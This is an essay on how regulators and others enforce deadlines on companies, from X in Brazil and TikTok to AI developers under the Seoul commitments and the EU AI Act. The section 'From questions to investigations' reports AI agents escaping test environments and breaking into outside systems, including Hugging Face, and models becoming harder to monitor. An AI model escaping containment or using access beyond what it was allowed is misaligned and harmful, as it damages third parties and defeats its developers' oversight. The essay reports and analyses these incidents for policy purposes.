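In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X, Elon Musk's social network, to block accounts accused of spreading disinformation. Musk refused for weeks. After an ultimatum from the judge, Alexandre de Moraes, X closed its Brazilian office on 17 August, dismissed its staff there and withdrew its legal representative (A Gazeta do Acre, 2024). X had in effect chosen to stop dealing with the court, since it left nobody in the country to receive an order.

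The court responded on 28 August by giving X 24 hours to name a new representative. X missed the deadline, and on 30 August Moraes suspended the network throughout Brazil. Five judges upheld the decision unanimously three days later, according to Brazil Reports' *X unblocked in Brazil following payment of fines*. X could return once it obeyed the earlier orders, paid its fines and appointed a representative.

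The court collected fines without X's cooperation. JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts following R$18.35 M transfer* (2024) reports that on 11 September Moraes ordered the transfer of 18.35 million reais (then about $3.3 million) to the treasury from frozen accounts belonging to X and Starlink, the satellite internet business of another of Musk's companies. X still did not name a representative. Later that month the court added a fine of 10 million reais because some Brazilians had regained access to the network for two days. Brasil de Fato reports that by 21 September X had appointed a representative and suspended the user accounts at issue. X paid what it still owed, at first into the wrong bank, and the court lifted the block on the network on 8 October.

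The money already taken does little to explain why X complied, because X held out for about ten more days after the transfer. The latest fine may have mattered more, since 5 million reais a day would have added up quickly. The most likely cause is the loss of the market, because Brazil was X's biggest in Latin America (Sahmkow, 2024) and rival networks were signing up millions of X's users. The court also gave X an achievable way to end the block. It listed its conditions on the first day and reopened the network the day after it confirmed the last payment.

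Unlike a fine, the block took a service away from millions of innocent users for 39 days, and it let Musk present himself as a defender of free speech against a judge he called a dictator. Starlink objected that it was a separate company and owed nothing. Taking money from an affiliate lets a court enforce penalties against a firm that has left the country, but it also gives other investors a reason to worry.

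On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there the next day. In April the Garante published a list of requirements with deadlines. By 30 April OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and ask users their age. It also had to run an advertising campaign by 15 May, submit a plan for proper age checks by 31 May, and have the checks running by 30 September. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the first deadline.

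The Garante combined a heavy first penalty with modest, precise demands, and gave the harder ones later deadlines. It is hard to say how much the Italian market itself mattered to OpenAI. When the Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024, the company said this was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the relevant period, which implies sales of less than €1 million. OpenAI may have cared more about the rest of Europe. Other European regulators had begun asking questions, and in mid-April 2023 they set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. If they had copied Italy, the company would have lost a much larger market.

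OpenAI had made the changes twenty months before the fine, so the fine can't have caused them, and a court in Rome later annulled it. The fine looked more like punishment than any other part of the case, but it was the least useful. A suspension has the advantage of taking effect while the legal dispute is still going on.

### Postponement: TikTok and Apple's commission

In April 2024 the US Congress gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that served TikTok would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified real progress towards a sale.

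ByteDance and its partners believed in the first date. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January, and TikTok went dark in the United States the next evening. It came back within a day, after President-elect Trump promised more time. Once in office he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he kept moving the date:

| Date of the president's order | New date |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
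| 4 April | 19 June |
| 19 June | 17 September |
| 16 September | 16 December |
| 25 September | 23 January 2026 |

On 22 January 2026, a day before the last of these dates, ByteDance handed control to a joint venture led by American and other non-Chinese investors. It kept 19.9 per cent, just under the legal limit, and continued to run the app's advertising and shopping business. The venture licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and retrains it on American data, although Congress had wanted to end cooperation over the algorithm. After a year of delay, ByteDance still had to sell, but on terms closer to its own.

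Postponing one deadline can sharply reduce the credibility of the next. Suppose a developer thinks the sender is equally likely to be firm, keeping nine dates out of ten, or soft, keeping one in ten. The developer then gives the first date a 50 per cent chance of holding. If the sender postpones, the developer concludes that the sender is probably soft and gives the second date only an 18 per cent chance. After another postponement, the chance falls to 11 per cent. The penalty of 40 in the original example worked only if the developer put its probability above 25 per cent, so on these assumptions a single postponement is enough to make the threat ineffective. The second does little further harm because little credibility is left.

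Real targets know more than the fact that a deadline has been delayed. ByteDance could see that the president wanted a deal and was negotiating one. It also could not have complied alone, because Beijing controlled the export of the algorithm. A sale seemed close in April 2025, until China withheld its approval in response to new American tariffs. Some extra time may have been unavoidable, but Congress had foreseen that and written a test for granting it, and the president extended the deadline without requiring ByteDance to pass the test. A sender that needs to postpone a deadline can limit the damage by stating in advance what would justify a delay and then following those terms.

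The app stores were more cautious than ByteDance. Apple and Google removed TikTok in January and did not restore it until mid-February, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be penalized. They had little to gain from carrying TikTok and much to lose, so a presidential promise was not enough. Cloud providers and payment companies might be just as cautious about serving a sanctioned AI developer.

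ACM also postponed enforcing its demand over Apple's commission. A court upheld the demand in June 2025, and ACM warned that Apple would owe €5 million a week, again up to €50 million, if it did not comply within six weeks. ACM then held off because the European Commission was negotiating with Apple about its fees under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law agreed in March 2022. In March 2026 ACM put off enforcement until six weeks after a ruling on Apple's appeal. By then, more than four years after the original order, Apple had paid no penalty over its commission.

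Apple probably learned less about ACM's resolve from this postponement than ByteDance learned about the president's from TikTok's extensions. The postponement depended on an outside event, and a stronger regulator, the Commission, had taken over the dispute. In April 2025 the Commission had fined Apple €500 million for restricting what apps could tell customers about other offers, and given it 60 days to comply. It could add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of Apple's average daily turnover, or roughly €50 million a day, which was as much as ACM could collect in total. Apple announced new terms on the last day. *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Apple agreed to overhaul its European fees from October to settle the dispute, and to cut its charge on in-app purchases to 26 per cent. Apple had already paid or set aside the €500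 million by then, so the prospect of daily penalties seems to explain the agreement better than the fine does.

### The Sullivan Principles

In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia who sat on the board of General Motors, persuaded twelve American companies to adopt a code for their operations in South Africa. They promised to desegregate their workplaces, pay black and white employees equally for equal work, and train black employees for better jobs. More than a hundred other companies joined later. Sullivan had no power to fine anyone, but a consulting firm graded the signatories every year, and companies used good grades to answer critics who wanted them to leave the country.

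The code improved conditions for those firms' employees, but apartheid continued. In May 1985 Sullivan said he would call on American companies to withdraw if South Africa had not abolished its apartheid laws by 31 May 1987. It had not done so, and on 3 June 1987 he asked the companies to leave within nine months and called for an American trade embargo.

Sullivan kept to his date, but the companies could not meet his demand, because only the South African government could repeal its laws, whereas the companies could do things like desegregate a canteen. The deadline gave companies a reason to lobby that government and prepare to leave, and a few did lobby it publicly. It put very little pressure on the government itself, which had far more to fear from its own population and from foreign banks.

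The timing suggests that the firms were responding mostly to pressures other than the deadline. General Motors and IBM announced in October 1986 that they were leaving, seven months before it. By then foreign banks had stopped renewing South African loans, the economy was weak, and American cities and universities were selling their shares in companies that stayed or refusing to buy from them. After Sullivan's call, many of the remaining signatories stayed and went on reporting under the code without him. Mobil stayed until 1989, then sold its business, which it blamed on Congress ending a tax credit for companies operating there. Some companies that left sold their factories to local managers and continued to supply them, so withdrawal was sometimes only partial.

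Sullivan's leverage was his endorsement, which had protected companies from investors and public buyers at home. He could withdraw it only once, and afterwards he had no influence over the firms that stayed. Whoever runs a voluntary code for AI developers can make much the same threat. It will influence a late signatory only if that company's customers or investors pay attention to who has signed, and it would be worth checking this before announcing a deadline.

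## What AI developers have done when safety deadlines fell due

Sullivan's code had a deadline, a public list of signatories and no fines. Governments gave AI developers a very similar arrangement in 2024. The European Union has had the power to fine developers since August 2026, so we can compare what they did before and after a missed deadline could lead to a fine.

### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text held in the policy database AGORA, sets out what signatories must do. Each has to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe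 what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or release the model. But the governments appointed nobody to judge the frameworks, and a company that missed the deadline faced no penalty beyond embarrassment. A company may also change its approach later if it gives public reasons.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. An older METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the companies that had not yet published one when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, still had only a draft.

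| | Original 16 signatories | Four that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| Published by the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver; xAI in draft | Magic |
| Published later in 2025 | xAI's final version | NVIDIA |
| Had not published by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

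Of the 13 original signatories that still had a framework to write, seven met the deadline, if xAI's draft counts. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs only in the first half of February 2025, within days of the summit.

The date clearly affected when these companies published, but they might have published anyway. Six companies are unlikely to finish such a document in the same fortnight by chance, so some had probably been holding a nearly finished text until the summit made it useful. They may also have been preparing for a code, then being drafted, under which the EU would ask for a framework.

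Some of the eight companies that never published the promised framework had little reason to. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed, and IBM and Samsung do not compete to build the most advanced models, though IBM did summarise its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral, the leading French developer, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, had less excuse. Neither had published a framework by the summer of 2026, well over a year after the deadline, and neither seems to have suffered for it.

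Publishing a framework also did not necessarily fulfil the promise. METR checked which common elements each of the 12 frameworks contained. Nine set capability thresholds, nine stated when the company would halt a release, and eight stated when it would halt development. Only six did all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. On a strict reading of the Seoul text, fewer than a third of the signatories had therefore done what they promised. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause.

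### xAI's own deadline

The draft that xAI brought to Paris applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development", and it did not explain how the company would choose or carry out safety measures. xAI said it would publish a final version by 10 May 2025, but it missed that date too. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed this out, and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) then reported it.

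xAI did not publish the final version until August 2025, about three months late. Publicity should have worked easily here, because xAI had chosen the date itself and only had to finish a document it had already started, and because Musk often warns about the dangers of AI. By August, EU law had begun to impose duties on developers, and xAI had just agreed to the safety chapter of the EU's code. The timing fits the legal date better than the bad press in May, although the press may have helped whoever inside xAI was trying to get the document finished.

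xAI's framework was also thin, much like the law Turkey passed to avoid suspension. It contains thresholds, but outside experts who assessed it in 2026 found no procedure linking them to decisions about releasing a model. If nobody has to act when a model crosses a threshold, it hardly matters where the threshold is.

### Scoring companies in public

Researchers have tried to make publicity more systematic by scoring companies against their promises. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to sign eight commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each using the original wording. They then searched what the 16 companies had published about themselves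 up to the end of 2024, and gave a point for each question where they found enough evidence that the company had kept its promise.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 per cent). The worst results were on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places.

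A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason not to describe how they protect model weights from theft. Some companies barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. But the White House had set up no way to check compliance, so outsiders could not tell whether a company that reported nothing had done nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories should report what they have done six months after signing. This is a good requirement for a first deadline because it is easy to meet and anyone can see whether a company has met it.

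The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Early signatories tended to score higher, but they also had the largest safety teams and the most to lose from a scandal, so they might have done most of the same things without signing.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card on safety. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but outside experts do the grading. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June. Five companies also answered a questionnaire. The table shows the grades alongside the Seoul commitments.

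| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

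Z.ai and Mistral, which signed but never published, did no better than Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed. A signature alone seems to be almost no evidence of how a company behaves. Companies that published tended to get better grades, but the companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to publish, and the panel was partly grading the published documents.

Between the winter 2025 edition and this one, Meta's grade rose, three companies' grades stayed the same and four fell; Mistral was new. If bad grades shamed companies into improving, the grades should have risen. But the panel had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, so some of the fall may come from a harder test.

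Even the improvements may have had little to do with publicity. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks, but the institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Over the same period, four of those five companies weakened or dropped their pledges to pause if a model became too dangerous, and they did not restore them when criticised. Publicity can probably get a company to release a nearly finished document sooner, but there is little sign that it can make a company keep a promise that would now hurt its business.

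### A year of law without penalties

The EU's AI Act separates the date on which a duty begins from the date on which anyone can enforce it:

- On 2 August 2025, duties began for developers of general-purpose AI models.
- On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to investigate developers, order changes and impose fines.
- By 2 August 2027, models that were on the market before August 2025 must also comply, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*.

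Every developer of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, but the Act exempts some open-source models from these two duties. The exemption does not cover models advanced enough to pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Developers of those models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

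A voluntary code, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed nothing. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. The main advantage of signing is that the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. This is a mild version of the inducement described earlier, and it was evidently not enough for Meta. But Meta was the only company whose grade rose in the 2026 index, so refusing to sign is a poor predictor of whether a company will improve.

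The year between the two August dates shows that a legal duty alone does little to make large developers comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked for summaries of training data that followed the Commission's template. Seven months after the duty began, they found none from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. They reviewed five summaries, mostly from smaller open-source projects, and all passed except Microsoft's summary for its Phi model. Small research teams managed the task, so the large companies can't plausibly have lacked the ability.

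OpenAI, Google and xAI had all published voluntary safety frameworks by then, but not the summary of training data that the law required. The likely reason is that a framework makes a company look responsible, whereas a summary of training data helps rivals and gives copyright holders evidence for lawsuits. While nobody could impose a penalty, the harm a company expected from publishing probably mattered more to it than the legal requirement.

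### The steps in the AI Act

The Commission does this work through its AI Office. *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act set out the steps the Commission can take.

| Step | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and other information by a set date | Whenever it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or through outside experts | If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
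| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Tell the developer to comply or to reduce a risk | For risk reduction, after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| Market restriction (Article 93) | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For a breach of the Act, or for failing to cooperate with an earlier step |

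The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request, refusing access to a model or disobeying an order. Its powers resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, except that the fine backs up every other step and is not really a separate layer. This is a sensible way to deal with developers that don't respond, because one that stops answering at any stage commits a new offence that is very easy to prove.

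The Commission also doesn't have to start with its mildest measures. Its rules of procedure, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), came into force on 10 August 2026 and let it order interim measures before opening a case, if the matter is urgent and a breach looks likely at first sight. Those measures can include keeping a model off the market, which would stop a developer from rushing out a release before a ban. When evaluating a model, the Commission may also ask for its source code and weights, and may tell the developer to switch off logging that would let it watch the tests.

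The Act is weaker as a schedule. The Commission sets dates for developers, who can ask for more time if they give reasons before the date passes. But the Commission has no deadline for reading their answers or for opening or closing a case. Before it fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The other main limit on timing is that it must impose the fine within five years of the breach. Each formal step, even another request for information, restarts the five years, usually up to a maximum of ten.

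Article 101 also omits the power to impose daily penalties. The term "periodic penalty payment" appears in the rules for setting the amount, but the paragraph that gives the Commission its power covers only fines. Perhaps the Commission could instead impose a new fine for each order that the developer disobeys.

The rules for ending a case are clearer. During talks with the AI Office, a developer whose model poses a systemic risk can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks the commitments, if it relied on misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly. Much like the provisional suspensions in the Clean Air Act, this gives the developer a definite way to end the case but lets the Commission resume it. Sechser's argument about fear of further demands still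 applies, because the risk from AI models may change significantly every few months, giving the Commission grounds to reopen the case.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, the AI Office sent two sets of requests. In the first, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. In the second, it asked more than 30 companies for a summary of their training data and an account of how they follow copyright law. These companies had neither published the summary nor joined the informal talks that Article 91 allows the AI Office to hold before it sends a request.

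Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives a different count, citing a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies had received requests across both subjects. The group that had skipped the talks may therefore have been smaller than 30.

Sources also disagree about when the AI Office sent the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers and so is well placed to know, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had already gone out. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner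 responsible, made that weekend.

A more important disagreement is over whether a company could safely ignore one of the letters, which were titled "Simple request for information". In several areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. According to Mondaq, this rule applies to certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, meaning products built on models. There is only one kind of request for the models themselves. Under Article 91 the developer "shall supply" the information, and under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply, including by not replying.

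If a letter is titled as simple and doesn't warn of fines for failing to reply, a company might still argue that it didn't know it had to reply, which could at least reduce the fine. Article 91 requires the letter to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not for failing to answer. The Commission could prevent this argument by adding a one-sentence warning to its next letter.

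Virkkunen said in November that the largest companies had replied, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The news site Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies and had also sent requests to Chinese companies. If Arab48's report is accurate, most of the companies that had stayed out of the informal talks answered a formal letter within about seven weeks.

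This is the closest so far to a test of staged pressure on disengaged AI developers, and the result is encouraging. The letter took the AI Office very little effort, asked mostly for things the companies already had to produce, and came with a possible fine. It worked rather like the small request suggested earlier as a test of a developer's silence. Some of the companies had probably stayed away because talking was optional and their lawyers saw no benefit in it.

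A company can reply without complying, and the Commission has not said how many companies failed to answer, how good the answers were, or how many training-data summaries have appeared since. Nor has it published a full list of the recipients. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that a spokesman at first declined to name any, saying that these were only simple requests and that the dialogue with all the companies was continuing. Confidentiality lets a company comply without seeming to give in, but it also prevents anyone outside the Commission from knowing whether a company that ignored its letter has suffered any consequence. The Commission could publish the number of companies that missed the date without naming them.

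### From questions to investigations

The requests that have led furthest went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been talking to the Commission all along. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

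The Commission has since moved up slowly:

1. In August it sent its first requests. Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients only in October, as AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports.
2. In November Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent both companies further questions about the incidents.
3. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or perhaps in January.

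The further questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg's sources say the Commission approached the two companies in October, not November. Officially, the Commission says only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies.

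If the cases open, the companies will probably argue that the Act does not apply. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, and these models were still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing as such, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources describe a slightly different theory, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research. A court may need years to decide between these readings. Meanwhile, the Commission could seek binding commitments, which would give it most of what it wants without a ruling.

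OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, reported their incidents and answered the letters sent to them, yet they look likely to be the first companies formally investigated. Investigating them first is defensible, because their models did the most obvious damage, but other developers may conclude that reporting an incident makes an investigation more likely.

Suppose an investigation does a developer 10 units of harm, and being caught hiding an incident does it 40. The developer is better off staying quiet if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. If the Commission treated developers that report promptly more gently, reducing the harm from an investigation to 5 units, that threshold would fall to 12.5 per cent. Virkkunen admitted in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing.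 The press discoveries suggest that concealment is risky. But companies' limited knowledge of their agents suggests that they have not noticed some of the incidents that go unreported, and a penalty can't make them report those.

The Commission could also reduce the problem by opening a case against a company that never answered its August letter, if there is one, at the same time as the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a case would need little technical work, since the offence is failing to reply. It would show other developers that not replying also has consequences.

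### Staff and threats from Washington

Soares reports that in July the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The compliance team therefore has about one person for each company that received a request in August. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and it can call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts. It is also building its own secure test environments so it does not have to rely on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

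Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, told Soares that such a small staff should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That is probably right if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. But each letter the AI Office fails to follow up makes its later letters less credible, so the office may do better to contact fewer companies and pursue every one that misses the deadline.

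The United States has threatened to retaliate against Europe for enforcing its rules on American technology companies. When the Commission said in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading AI developers are American, so enforcing the AI Act carries the same risk, and Bloomberg expects formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. Retaliation would largely hurt people who have nothing to do with AI, such as European exporters, and they would press their governments to stop enforcement.

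So far the threat has not visibly stopped anything. The Commission sent its first requests about a month after Trump's remark, and in September Google changed how it displays search results so that they no longer favour its own services. But sending requests is the easiest enforcement step, so a developer can infer little from it about whether the Commission will ever restrict an American model.

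Politics in Washington may also have shifted. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, EU officials hope a weaker president will be more willing to agree on global rules. Virkkunen pointed out that several American states are also investigating AI incidents, which makes it harder to present European cases as an attack on American business.

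Three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, they called for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Touzet said in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Six months from 2 August is the beginning of February 2027, so cases opened in December or January would fall just within that period. If the Commission delays them further, it would do well to explain why and give a new date, or developers will suspect that it is afraid of the US government.

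## Whether consequences can be fast and heavy enough, and who could impose them

AI models can change a great deal in six months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes in half its attempts. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If the party imposing penalties spread its demands over 24 months, the time horizon would, at that rate, double between six and seven times before the last penalty fell due.

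| Time from demand to penalty | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 18 months, as in the Clean Air Act | 5 | 32 times |
| 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 times |

The best public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. A hundred times that is about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. A safety framework written for models sold at the first deadline would probably be useless for models sold at the last one.

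Naam questions this measure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons and slower growth. But even if the true doubling time were twice as long, horizons would still grow tenfold in 24 months.

A regulator would also find it hard to measure the pace for itself. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

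A reasonable rule of thumb is to fit the whole schedule into one doubling, or about 110 days. A sender could give the developer two weeks to name a responsible person and another 30 days to publish the document, and then start a daily penalty. That leaves about two months to decide whether the model is dangerous enough to justify suspending sales. The 21 days that the AI Act gives a developer to answer preliminary findings would fit this schedule, though the Commission would have to work much faster than it has so far.

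### What a fine costs a fast-growing company

The AI Act caps fines for most large developers at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. That is about 11 days' revenue for a company with steady sales, and it can be far less for one that is growing quickly.

In the third quarter of 2026, the largest fine the Commission could have imposed on Anthropic was 3 per cent of its 2025 revenue, which equalled between 14 and 30 hours of revenue at that quarter's rate. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, or about $185 million a day, up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Fortune (2026) puts revenue for the second quarter of 2025 at $787 million, and GDN Online's *Anthropic revenue surges 14 fold in Q2* gives $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026. If revenue rose every quarter, the total for 2025 was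 between about $3.6 billion and $7.7 billion, and the maximum fine was between $108 million and $231 million.

The maximum fine will rise sharply on 1 January 2027, when 2026 becomes the preceding year. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its turnover for 2026 will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine will be $1.5 billion, or eight days' revenue at the current rate. This is a rare case in which a sender gains by waiting. A fine of that size might hurt more than its share of revenue suggests, since Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

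Growth also undermines the assumption, in the numerical example from earlier sections, that a quarter's delay is always worth 10 to the developer. If delay lets a developer keep selling its models on its old terms, the value of delay should rise with sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47 per cent in the third.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
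|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty at probability 0.9 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 36 |
| Value of delay, no growth | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of delay, growing 47% a quarter | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| Value of delay, growing 144% a quarter | 10 | 24 | 60 |

Without growth, the developer complies in the second quarter. With growth of 47 per cent it complies in the third, and with growth of 144 per cent it never complies, even though the penalties rise eightfold. A schedule that looks steep when a legislature passes it may therefore be too weak to secure compliance by the time it is used.

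The simplest remedy is to set a daily penalty as a share of the developer's average daily revenue in its latest quarter. The right share depends on what the developer is being asked to do. Suppose that holding back a new model would cost it a tenth of its revenue for as long as the delay lasts. To make holding back worthwhile, the penalty would have to exceed 11 per cent of daily revenue if the developer thinks it is 90 per cent likely to be penalised, and 20 per cent if it thinks the chance is 50 per cent. Few regulators can impose penalties that large, and even the daily penalties under the Digital Markets Act stop at 5 per cent. Publishing an overdue document costs much less, so a penalty of 1 per cent, or nearly $2 million a day for Anthropic, would probably be enough.

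Unlike a fine, a suspension takes away the sales that make delay worthwhile, however fast they are growing. Whoever imposes the consequences should probably use suspension when demanding that a developer hold back a dangerous model, and reserve fines for late paperwork.

### The Pentagon's deadline

The US government penalised Anthropic twice in 2026. The penalties show how quickly a government can act against a leading developer and how the developer may respond, though neither was meant to enforce an agreed safety commitment, and neither is a good model for doing so.

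The first dispute was over military use. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop these exceptions, and it refused.

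President Trump penalised Anthropic the same day by telling federal agencies to stop using its products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth allowed six months for another supplier to take over and called the decision "final", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The formal determination that Anthropic was a "supply-chain risk" followed on 3 March.

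The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts:

- On 9 March it sued in California, and on 26 March a judge there temporarily blocked one of the designations, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports.
- On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)).
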